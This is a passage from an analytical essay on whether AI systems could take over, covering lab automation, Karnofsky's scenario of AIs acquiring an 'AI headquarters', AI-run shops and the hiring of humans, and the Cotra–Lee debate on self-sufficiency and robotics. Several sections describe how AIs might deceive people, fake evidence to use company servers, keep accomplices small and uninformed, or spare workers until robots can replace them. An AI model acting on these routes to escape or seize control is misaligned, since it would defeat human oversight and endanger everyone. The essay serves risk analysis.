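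Each mixture was meant to react for 20 hours, so the six rounds involved only five days of unavoidable waiting, if all the plates in a round could run at once. The project took six months, and most of that time must have gone on things that more machines, better organisation or faster staff could in principle have shortened. An estimate that treats the full length of a laboratory project as fixed would therefore greatly understate how much AI could speed up work of this kind.

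Writing instructions for laboratory machines is no longer much of an obstacle, at least for standard equipment. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote programs for a commercial liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA. Its first drafts often contained errors in the robot's programming language, but it corrected them after seeing the error messages, and all three experiments worked. The model had a lower success rate in tests on the robot maker's simulator, apparently because it did not always check its work there.

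Unfamiliar equipment is harder for AI to use. *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites a chemistry laboratory that let AI agents call on its automated workstations. Experts judged only 24.9 per cent of the 607 procedures sent to the machines to be executable. Xu and colleagues themselves gave Claude Opus 5.5 a general-purpose robot arm, cameras and ordinary instruments, including a hot plate that the arm had to set by turning a knob. Claude wrote programs to control the arm and saved the useful ones for later sessions.

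Claude's first attempt to pour 20 grams of liquid took more than 21 minutes, including thinking and programming time. The third pour, with a different target and the cup in a new position, took less than nine. When the researchers took away the saved programs, a pour took 23 minutes, so the improvement came from experience. In another task, Claude measured how much liquid kept arriving after the arm stopped pouring, and made a rule to stop early. Claude could write down and reuse exactly what a person would learn by feel.

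Claude finally combined these skills in a four-hour procedure for making an electrically conductive gel. At one point the arm dropped a lid that Claude believed it was holding, but Claude saw the lid on the bench in a camera image and picked it up again. One of the two gels conducted exactly as well as a gel made by hand, and the other about 60 per cent better, which is within the normal range for such gels but not very consistent. Throughout the experiments, a human operator was there to refill containers, swap vessels, change cables and deal with anything out of the arm's reach.

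| Project | What AI did | What machines did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main study | Proposed changes and interpreted results | Routine instruments only | All the bench work |
| Smith and colleagues | Designed mixtures and interpreted results | Mixed, incubated and measured | Prepared and loaded supplies, fixed faulty ingredients, ran the final tube tests |
| *ABC-Bench* | Wrote and corrected the robot's program | Assembled the DNA | Set the task and confirmed the product |
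| Xu and colleagues | Programmed the arm and checked each step | Poured, heated, carried and measured | Refilled, swapped vessels, changed cables, set safety limits |

A new employee could learn much of the remaining human work in a few days, but some of it is harder, such as working out why an ingredient gives erratic results and then reformulating it. Jia and colleagues say this kind of troubleshooting takes years to learn, though GPT-5 was at least able to spot that something was wrong in Ginkgo's laboratory.

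Better language models alone would not remove the remaining obstacles. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, notes that automated laboratories are older than language models and still depend on much other engineering. It adds that a laboratory may be well integrated but able to do only a narrow range of physical tasks, or dexterous but hard to connect to an AI. Ginkgo's machines are fast, but they handle samples in standard plates. The arm that Claude controlled can use equipment made for people, but it took several minutes to pour a cup of liquid. To do original research with nobody in it, a laboratory would need both that speed and that flexibility, as well as machines to restock and repair it.

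## Could AI act through people and networks instead of a body?

When GPT-5 needed extra ingredients in Ginkgo's laboratory, the staff bought them because helping it was their job, so it did not have to trick or threaten anyone. An AI attempting a takeover would also need people's help, or machines that people own, but it would be using them against the interests of almost everyone. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AIs no more capable than people could do this if there were enough of them. Lee was responding to an essay by Karnofsky when he imagined an AI trying to build an army.

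### Hundreds of millions of remote workers

Karnofsky considers AIs that can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. He sets aside why they would turn on people and asks only whether they would win if they did so together.

His estimate of their number rests on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. For an AI arriving around 2036, he assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing that trained the model could therefore run it for

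10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years. Packed into a single year, that is 300 million workers, about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be 30 million. One reader objected that a company that had spent nearly all its money on training could not afford to run so many. Karnofsky replied that investors would probably put up the same sum again once the AI had proved its worth, and that computing would keep getting cheaper.

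In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs would earn money, perhaps by trading or inventing things, and use it to rent more computers and run more copies. Their main weakness is that people could switch off the servers, so they would look for an "AI headquarters", a place where they could operate without interference. They might use lies, threats or a sincere promise of good treatment under AI rule to persuade people to rent the buildings in their own names. Or the AIs might secretly use a company's servers while faking evidence that they were working for the company. The AIs at the headquarters would then acquire factories and weapons until attacking them no longer seemed worth the losses, as is true of many small countries today. When they acted against humans, AIs elsewhere would join in, and people who shut those AIs down would lose the robots and services they relied on.

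Karnofsky offers several ways AIs could get money, allies and equipment, so blocking one would not defeat his argument. But every version of it requires the AIs to have somewhere to run that people cannot or will not shut down, and having 300 million AIs rather than one does not remove that requirement.

### What rival governments would change

One critic who worked through the scenario in 2022 doubted that a company would get this far undisturbed. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. The critic cited estimates that the price was halving every two and a half to four years, which would reduce the cost to between $160 billion and $740 billion by 2036. A government would probably fund and direct a project of that size.

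Rival governments would then see the project as a threat to their survival. The critic expected them to consider sabotage or even a military strike, and to have similar AI of their own within six months to two years. That leaves little time for hundreds of millions of AI scientists to get rich, since most inventions need prototypes, trials and regulatory approval before anyone can sell them. Organising so many workers would also be hard. A million drones watching a city may be easier to direct than a thousand analysts, because the analysts have to avoid undoing one another's work. But AIs could manage other AIs, and the critic accepted that scientific research might divide up easily.

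These objections make it less likely that a private company's AIs could quietly grow rich, but they do much less to rule out a takeover. The critic still thought a takeover was plausible and didn't think it depended on such large numbers. A government in a race would want its AI in a fortified site with its own power supply and a staff cut off from the outside world. It would in effect build the headquarters that Karnofsky's AIs had to obtain by deception, and it might well have its AIs work on weapons. A government that was behind would also be tempted to skip safety work to catch up.

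Rivalry between governments would make it harder for the AIs to cooperate. Copies of a single model might cooperate easily because they had the same training, but it is less clear that they would cooperate with models that another government had trained to defeat them. Foreign spies would also be watching the site, but they would expect to see a secret military programme there and might not be able to tell whether the AI was still obeying its government.

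### The plan to keep AI offline

Karnofsky assumed that his AIs could use the internet, but earlier writers often discussed keeping powerful AI off it. In 2002, Yudkowsky argued with people who thought developers could safely seal an AI inside a computer and let it communicate only with them. He played the AI in two typed conversations, and both people playing its guard agreed to let it out. He kept the conversations private, so outsiders cannot judge how he did it. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested confining AI to simulated worlds until developers understood how it behaved, though he doubted that the confinement could be complete if people were to learn anything from the AI.

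Chalmers and Yudkowsky's opponents were describing what careful developers could do. If they had been predicting what companies would do, they would have been badly wrong. A series of experiments by Andon Labs, an AI safety company that has AI run real businesses, shows how fast access has widened. In the first, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a version of Claude ran a small office shop in spring 2025. It could search the web, but its email tool could not send real emails. By the second phase, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), it could browse websites and create links for collecting payments, but it still had to ask a human before buying anything.

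Andon Labs then gave an AI manager called Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). The shop opened in April 2026. That September, about eighteen months after working with imitation email, the company announced Pion, a platform on which other people can hand their businesses to AI agents equipped with email, a phone, banking and a web browser. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes Pion as a research preview with a waiting list.

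Isolation is now mainly a precaution during development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, and that it has since run its frontier training without live internet access. This makes it harder for an AI to escape before its release, but offers no protection once a customer has connected the finished model to a bank account.

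### Can an AI run a business?

An AI with money to spend may still be bad at making more. The office shop lost money in its first month under its AI manager, nicknamed Claudius. Claudius turned down $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that it could have bought online for $15. It sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. It also invented a conversation with a supplier's employee who did not exist, then said it would put on a blue blazer and make deliveries in person.

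The second phase went much better, with newer models and better tools. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. An AI "chief executive" helped less. It cut the number of discounts by about 80 per cent but tripled the number of refunds. Customers had also begun to tire of haggling, which may explain some of the improvement.

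People could still exploit Claudius. One employee almost got it to sign a contract for future onion deliveries, which is illegal under American law. Another convinced it, with no evidence, that a colleague had been elected the shop's chief executive, and the organisers had to take back control. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* ran a version of the experiment and talked the AI into giving away its entire stock.

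Luna has not made a profit either. According to Slashdot's summary of a visit by SFGate, Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September 2026, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI. When the reporter tried to buy an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops.

These results are weak evidence of the most an AI could earn. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, and it is hard for anyone to get rich selling candles and board games. Karnofsky had trading and research in mind, where an AI can work at its own speed and does not need passing customers. The shops are better evidence of how an AI handles people who want something from it. Karnofsky's AIs would have to pay, threaten or deceive their allies for years without being cheated or exposed, and Claudius was fooled into giving away snacks. A newer model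 might be much harder to fool, but nobody has shown that in a business where people are determined to trick it.

### Who does what the AI asks?

AI has had more success at finding workers. Good Morning America reported that Luna wrote a job advertisement, posted it on Indeed and other sites, invited 20 applicants to telephone interviews and offered jobs to a handful. The founders said they watched without intervening. Some applicants got an offer after about three minutes, while others with strong technical backgrounds got none, at least one of them because they lacked retail experience. Fortune (2026) describes another Andon agent doing the same to find a barista for a café.

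Managing the workers has been harder. One of Luna's workers was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and kept issuing warnings and arranging training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to check its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

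Another employee told IEEE Spectrum that "It's almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the back room because he does not want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still calls it a decent manager and likes its flexibility about time off.

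At Andon's café in Stockholm, an AI called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to the account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). The baristas put its stranger purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

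The baristas could catch these mistakes because they knew what a café was for. An AI that hid its purpose from its helpers would lose much of the common sense that has kept these businesses going. Someone who thinks he is fitting out an ordinary warehouse, for example, cannot warn the AI that the building is wrong for a secret weapons plant.

The staff also have good reasons to cooperate that have little to do with the AI. Andon Labs is their legal employer, guarantees their pay and says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. They know who to complain to, and they have no reason to think that selling candles will hurt anyone. Their work shows that people will take orders from an AI for months when a company they can hold to account is responsible for the AI, but not that they would do so for an AI acting on its own.

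### Errands and accomplices

RentAHuman, a website launched in early February 2026, comes closer to letting AI hire people without a company in between. People list their skills and location, AI agents find them through a software connection and assign them tasks, and the workers receive cryptocurrency when they finish. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* says the site seems like a joke "and probably is", although the site's founder reported 10,000 users within 48 hours.

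RentAHuman's later figures are hard to interpret. The founder's profile at Y Combinator, a programme that invests in start-ups, gives 500,000 users and monthly revenue of $20,000 after two weeks, or four cents per user. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that the site claimed more than 70,000 registered people when researchers could find only 83 visible profiles, and that it had connected about 70 AI agents. One agent offered $40 for collecting a parcel from a post office. Thirty people applied, but the task remained undone. A reporter for Ars Technica looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

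Thirty applicants for one parcel job suggest that willing people are not scarce, at least for harmless jobs. The site lacked serious work and a reliable way to get it finished. Both could improve quickly, and an AI could also use ordinary couriers and freelance sites, whose workers would not need to know that the customer was an AI.

But a takeover would need more than errands. Someone would have to keep servers running after the authorities had ordered them shut down, or lie to investigators about who owned a building. People who did this would know they were hiding something, even if they did not know the whole plan.

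| Kind of help | What the person knows | Evidence so far | What it could do for an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single errand | The task, but perhaps not the customer or purpose | Many applicants on RentAHuman, but little sign of finished work | Collect a parcel, inspect a site |
| A lasting job | That an AI gives the orders, for an ordinary purpose | Months of work at Andon's shop, with a human employer | Run premises and handle deliveries |
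| Secret cooperation | That the AI is evading human control | None from these experiments | Protect servers and property from shutdown |

The number of accomplices matters because any one of them can expose the others. Suppose, for illustration, that each independently has a 5 per cent chance of going to the authorities in a given year. The chance that all stay silent for the year is then about 60 per cent with ten accomplices (0.95¹⁰) and about 8 per cent with fifty. An AI could improve its odds by keeping the group small, paying well or telling each person as little as possible, but a small group with little information can do less.

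This calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to keep the secret, which is doubtful. Members of a criminal gang may betray one another for separate reasons, but the staff of a secret government laboratory could all stay silent for the same reason, such as patriotism. They would believe they were protecting their country's secrets and might never learn that they were also protecting the AI's. An AI that needed a lasting conspiracy would therefore do much better to work inside an institution that people already obey than to recruit strangers on the internet.

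Institutions also own the equipment. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise tried to get a robot dog to perform tasks. A team using Claude got more done, and faster, than a team with only the internet. This is good evidence that AI can help people operate unfamiliar machines. But the people already had the robot and chose to involve Claude. How much equipment AI systems come to control will likewise depend largely on how much of it people decide to connect to them.

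### How quickly will people hand over important work?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades. Their April 2025 essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of AI methods from product development and from people's decisions to adopt the products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, so a sudden jump in models' abilities need not quickly change what companies and governments let them do.

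Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from about 50 uses of prediction software to make decisions about individuals, such as assessing the risk that a defendant will reoffend or that a parent will mistreat a child. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor say safety is a major reason, because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will fail, as hospitals found with the sepsis tool. Regulation often enforces this caution. They also argue headline figures exaggerate how far chatbots have spread. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

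The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. Its opening example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In July 2025 its developer released an untested update, after which Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. The developer took it down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

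The reply also cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Much of this use bypassed hospitals and law firms. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training to install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask if anything is missing. The AI Futures Project suggests that President Trump's 2025 tariffs may have come from a chatbot, because four popular models recommended much the same odd formula, though the government denied it.

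Narayanan and Kapoor show that institutions had been slow to let complex AI *decide*, while the AI Futures Project shows that individuals were quick to *consult* it. A doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion can still ignore the answer, just as Luna's employee ignores requests to check the back room. The Grok case shows that a company will release an untested product and keep it running after a disgraceful failure, but a chatbot's posts don't need anything like the approval that a medical device needs. If the tariff story were true, it would be the best evidence of careless use at the highest level.

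In a takeover, an AI that advises people would have a different kind of power from one that makes decisions itself. An AI that advised thousands of officials could slant their decisions without formal authority, but it would lose that influence once they became suspicious. An AI that ran factories or drones directly could keep using them after people objected, at least until someone cut it off. Slow adoption of AI in high-stakes work therefore protects people mainly against direct control, which Karnofsky's AIs need to defend a headquarters.

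Average adoption rates can mislead here, because a takeover would not require every hospital and factory to adopt AI. The AI Futures Project names three groups whose decisions matter most: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and start using their own models immediately. In one survey, 51 per cent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week, and in the summer of 2025 the American defence department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. These figures show interest and spending, but not whether any AI could fire a weapon or move troops without a person's approval, which someone estimating the risk would most like to know.

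The two sides disagree least about heavy industry. The AI Futures Project accepts that there are more barriers there, especially if companies have to build robots and refit factories, but it expects AI to help overcome them, partly by dealing with bureaucracy.

Narayanan and Kapoor are hopeful because inventions take a long time to come into use. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so individuals and governments have many points at which to shape what happens. That is true of an AI that a hospital or an army has to approve, but an AI that had escaped and rented its own servers would not pass through those points. Karnofsky argued that if people held back and ran only a few AIs, a single escaped copy would find plenty of computers for rent and few competitors for them. It would also find fewer robots and AI-run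 weapons to seize, so it would depend more on human accomplices.

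## Could AI keep running without human workers?

An AI that won control with the help of accomplices would still depend on the people who run power stations, mines and chip factories. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI, which no longer has this dependence, as a population of AI systems that, with its chips, factories, power supply and robots, could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

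Cotra proposed this milestone because people were arguing over whether AGI had already arrived, and she wanted one that was harder to water down. Reaching it depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI might know how to make every repair a power grid needs, but if engineers still did the work and few robots existed, the AI would probably shut down soon after the engineers died. Cotra expects regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks to keep this gap between ability and use open for no more than a couple of years in the AI industry, partly because AI companies could take over the work of any supplier that was slow to automate.

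### The chain an AI would have to maintain

Electricity is the most urgent need, since a data centre that loses grid power stops when its backup supply runs out. Servers and cooling equipment fail more gradually, and chips can last for years. An AI that lost its human workers would therefore have some time to learn to make new chips, if it could keep the power on. It would need the long chip supply chain that starts with high-purity quartz, and its robots would need motors, batteries and sensors from other factories.

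People still do jobs all along this chain. Lee gave most of these examples in his debate with Cotra:

| Part of the chain | A job that still needs a person |
|---|---|
| Power | Repairing an overhead line |
| Communications | Climbing poles and moving through crawl spaces to connect optical fibre |
| Mines | Doing, on the spot, the small part of the work that machines cannot |
| Chip factories | Knowing which settings keep one particular machine from failing |
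| Data centres | Replacing a failing server |
| Robots | Repairing a robot when it breaks |

Cotra points out that an AI population could grow for a while without new factories by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once it could get no more out of existing chips, it would have to build new factories. Later it would have to replace exhausted sources of materials, cope with the heat and pollution from its own industry, and protect itself against geomagnetic storms, which are caused by the sun and can damage power grids. Her definition is demanding because it includes the word "indefinitely", so an AI could fall short of it and still outlast humanity by years.

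### Extinction and takeover have different requirements

An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too, so an AI with long-term plans would have a strong reason to wait. An AI that overestimated its independence might still attack too early, and so might one that people had ordered to use a weapon.

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a report on whether AI could cause human extinction. According to The Sociable's summary of the report, an AI trying to do so with a pandemic would need, among other things, the objective of causing extinction, a robust way of acting in the physical world, and a way to survive without human maintainers, who would disappear as the disease spread. Human helpers or generally capable robots could meet the second requirement, but only machines could meet the third. Scientific American's *Could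 AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by a scientist at RAND, accordingly argues that wiping out humanity would be harder than many people believe.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also treats extinction as a claim that needs its own argument. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, and some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster, so anyone who predicts extinction must explain why every attempt to intervene, survive or adapt would fail.

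For an AI acting on its own, Sienicki and Sienicki examine five properties:

- *Capability* is what the AI can do, such as scientific reasoning or planning.
- *Autonomy* is how far it can choose and carry out actions without approval.
- *Access* is the set of channels through which it can affect anything, including people who act on its advice.
- *Persistence* is how long its activity can continue.
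- *Strategic competence* is skill at anticipating opponents and adapting to them.

They stress that the five properties are not a checklist. For example, an AI without persistence could still take a single action with lasting consequences. They also do not estimate the probability of extinction. An AI could have all five properties while people staffed every power station it used. Even persistence may come from institutions that keep a system running because they rely on it.

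Reliance on an AI system can make it hard to switch off. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to shut an AI down but have no workable way to do without it. An AI that needed human workers could therefore still have more bargaining power than the people it governed, if they needed it more urgently than it needed them. If hospitals and food deliveries would fail within days of a shutdown, power workers would find it hard to carry out a threat to cut off the data centres.

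### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, divides progress toward full automation into stages according to how much output an industry would lose if people stopped working in it. In farming, the loss would always have been 100 per cent. Yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent without modern machinery, but combine harvesters still need people to operate them.

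An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines can first produce any output without people. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would slow it down more than losing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy. A computer playing alone wins more games per dollar than a computer with a human partner, who can avoid weakening its play only by agreeing with every move.

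Cotra applies the thresholds both to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI. They might look like this:

| Threshold | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Agents left alone for years write a lot of bad code but still improve AI a little | Machines left alone keep some power on and make a trickle of chips |
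| Parity | A company would lose more by giving up its AI than by dismissing its researchers | The chip and power industries would lose more by giving up their AI and robots than by sending their workers home |
| Supremacy | Human researchers only slow the work down | People in mines, factories and power stations only get in the way |

Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and said she would not be shocked if it already had. It would be hard to tell, because no company has a reason to hand its research to AIs that can barely do it. She guessed that parity would take another couple of years and supremacy one more. The resulting AIs would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems, so automating production would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Sceptics would say that most of the difficulty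 lies in this last step.

Self-sufficiency requires slightly more than adequacy, because machines wear out. As an invented example, suppose a fifth of an AI population's chips fail each year, and machines working alone can make only enough new ones to replace 0.5 per cent of the original stock. The stock will shrink until the number failing each year equals the number made:

remaining share = 0.005 / 0.2 = 0.025

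The population would fall to 2.5 per cent of its original size but could then survive, as long as the chip factories and power stations could also be maintained. A small industry might therefore keep some AI running. But if one essential machine wore out faster than the others could replace it, production would eventually stop.

### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. In a 2026 debate with Cotra, Lee put the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median forecast was fifty years, and he gave a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

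Lee's main reason was that robots have repeatedly spread more slowly than he expected. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where a company called Starship was using small wheeled robots to deliver lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Expanding did not seem to require any major breakthrough, and the company has since grown a great deal, but most places still have no delivery robots. Lee could not say exactly why, though he suspected maintenance costs and thin profits. Once someone builds a prototype humanoid robot with all the physical abilities of a person, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years to produce hundreds of millions of affordable ones.

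Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software in parallel while AI becomes much more intelligent. Part of her probability also comes from scenarios in which a superintelligence invents tiny self-copying machines and has little need for ordinary robots. Some of the gap between the forecasts therefore comes from disagreement about superintelligence rather than robots.

Cotra asked Lee to suppose that everyone agreed some robot body was as good as a human one, and that production doubled every year. Would it be right to extrapolate that growth until there were enough robots? Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall quite predictably as output grows, but he did not think the same was true of repairs. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut, but a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because of a worn motor isn't worth buying.

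A robot workforce could maintain itself and still be too unreliable for companies to want. Suppose a robot breaks down after every 100 hours of work and other robots need 10 hours to fix it. Repairs then take up 10 per cent of the robots' working time. That might ruin a business competing with human workers, but an AI with no humans left could tolerate it. If each repair took 100 hours, the robots could do nothing except repair one another. Lee's objection is therefore strongest against the first stage, when companies have to want robots enough to buy millions of them. He conceded that an AI needing only a thousand robots could manage with ones that broke down every week.

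They also disagreed about the tacit knowledge of chip-factory workers. Cotra gave two ways around the need for it. Developers could train AI on the workers' tasks, because making more chips is lucrative, or AI could become good enough at learning to start a new job badly and improve by trial and error. Lee doubted that replacing the workers would make a factory run much faster. He supposed that most routine tasks were already automated and that people stayed mainly to fix machines. Neither claimed to know the industry well, and Cotra suggested finding out how automated TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, already is.

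Lee and Cotra's most general disagreement was over the last 1 per cent of tasks. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and a person to do the rest, because a robot bolted to the floor plus someone to bring it boxes is cheaper than a humanoid. On this view, most work could be automated and people would still be needed. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining tasks together, much as language models learned essay writing, coding and history at around the same time. For a long time before that, programmers had automated only narrow skills such as arithmetic and chess.

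### How many people does AI need?

Cotra guessed that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. Lee did not object, and he thought that even a society in which AI told everyone what to do through earpieces would need about as many. Nobody has counted, and Cotra would like researchers to go through the whole supply chain, work out how many people could die without affecting the AIs, and track how that number changes.

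Even if machines did nearly all the work, AI could still depend on many people. If 30 million workers are needed to keep AI running, automating 99 per cent of their work would leave 300,000, automating 99.9 per cent would leave 30,000, and automating 99.99 per cent would leave 3,000. These figures assume that the remaining work could be shared out evenly, which Lee pointed out is impossible because a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile.

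Reducing the number of workers an AI needs to thousands would still matter a great deal because, as Cotra argued, a small number of willing or coerced people could then be enough. An AI that depends on 30 million workers has to keep a large part of the economy going to support them and their families, and a strike could seriously hurt it. An AI that needs only 3,000 could house them in a few guarded places and let everyone else die. If no authorities were left, it also wouldn't have to worry about a worker reporting it, as it would when recruiting accomplices before a takeover. An AI that was not yet self-sufficient could therefore cause human extinction, provided it spared its workers until robots could replace them.

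### Hands or brains?

How soon the number falls depends partly on whether robots mainly lack good bodies or good control software. In September 2025, Rodney Brooks argued in detail in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the problem is touch. Brooks's companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money.

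Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles, drops a match she cannot pick up again, and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* mentions one robot hand with 17 touch sensors and another with 94. Robot hands are also weak. The average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, while a leading five-fingered robot hand could hold four.

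Brooks's second argument is about the lack of data on touch. AI learned to recognise speech and images from recordings, made with technology that engineers had spent decades developing for human listeners and viewers. Nobody has developed a similar way to record touch and play it back. Companies such as Figure and Tesla have therefore been training humanoids on videos of people at work, which don't capture the forces the workers' hands apply. Brooks adds that no one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry, where the usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws much like those of the 1960s. He predicts that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

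Better AI could help design better robot hands, but Inference Magazine argues that it could not do so by thought alone. Researchers are trying out artificial skins and muscles, and simulation is a poor substitute for testing how a material holds up after a month of hard use.

A reader of the magazine answered that people can learn to operate almost any remote-controlled robot within hours. A superintelligent AI should, almost by definition, do at least as well, so it could use existing robots without waiting for better ones. One way to test the two views is to see which jobs a skilled person can do through a remote-controlled robot. For those jobs, the robot's body is good enough and only the control software is missing, while Brooks is right about the rest. Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who finds that operators can fold towels this way but have little control over individual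 fingers, no sense of touch and a precision of only one to three centimetres.

The match experiment also gives some reason to think that robots could manage with a poor sense of touch, because the woman did light the match. She knew how to do the task and could compensate for her numb fingertips, although she took 21 seconds longer and could still feel with the rest of her hand. Lee similarly conceded that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, perhaps after someone had fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

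Software has clearly improved since Brooks wrote. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's humanoids completed 56 per cent of their attempts to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes they had never been in. A version trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed only 9 per cent. The data alone produced a large gain, though the robots still failed almost half the time. But Holson had identified folding towels as a job that needs little force or touch, so we cannot infer from this result whether the same robots could pick up a match.

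It is also unclear how well robots cope with unfamiliar tasks. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a physical AI safety laboratory, note that the model π0.5 works in kitchens and bedrooms it was not trained in, but that models trained on large robot datasets still fail at kinds of handling missing from their training. They doubt that a superintelligent language model would simply "solve" robotics, because acting in the physical world takes many different abilities, which AI would acquire over time, through use.

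### Robots at work in 2026

Production of humanoid robots has risen quickly. *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that manufacturers shipped 13,000 to 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The American companies Figure, Tesla and Agility each shipped only a few hundred. For the first half of 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports an industry group's count of more than 40,000 from China alone, or 97 per cent of the world total. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a much lower figure of more than 22,000. Both counts for those six months exceed the estimate for all of 2025.

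Lee said a rapid rise in robot numbers would count against his view, and that rise now seems to have begun. But he presumably meant robots that customers bought because they were useful, and *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li 2026) describes an industry whose output has exceeded proven demand. Li argues that manufacturers have shown they can build humanoids in large numbers and now have to show that the machines work reliably and cheaply enough to justify that output. Government support and venture capital have paid for much of the expansion, so sales are weaker evidence of usefulness than they would be in an ordinary market.

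The best results come from narrow factory jobs. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes Aitu's robots, which separate pieces of soft, slippery fabric for sewing, a delicate task. For one type of product and fabric, Aitu reports a success rate of 97 per cent and estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months. If factories confirm that estimate, Brooks's ten years will look much too long. Another robot, the G2, taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds for a worker. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) suggests that people remain faster at other jobs.

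In another trial, the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, but one shift is too short to show that a robot is reliable enough for an unattended factory. A robot that averaged one mistake every 760 tasks, or about every two hours and forty minutes at that pace, would still have about a one in twenty chance of finishing such a shift without an error. A human colleague can correct an occasional mistake in seconds. With nobody there, a dropped part may stop the line until another robot can recognise the problem and fix it.

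Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, told Xinhua that humanoids do individual processes well but cannot run a whole production flow without people. In *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), other executives similarly describe robots that struggle when a task calls for intuition or a departure from the programmed routine. These accounts are close to Lee's picture, in which people work alongside robots and handle the exceptions. They also support Cotra's view that robots' brains are their weaker part, since recognising and handling an exception is largely a mental skill.

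### Waymo's slow spread

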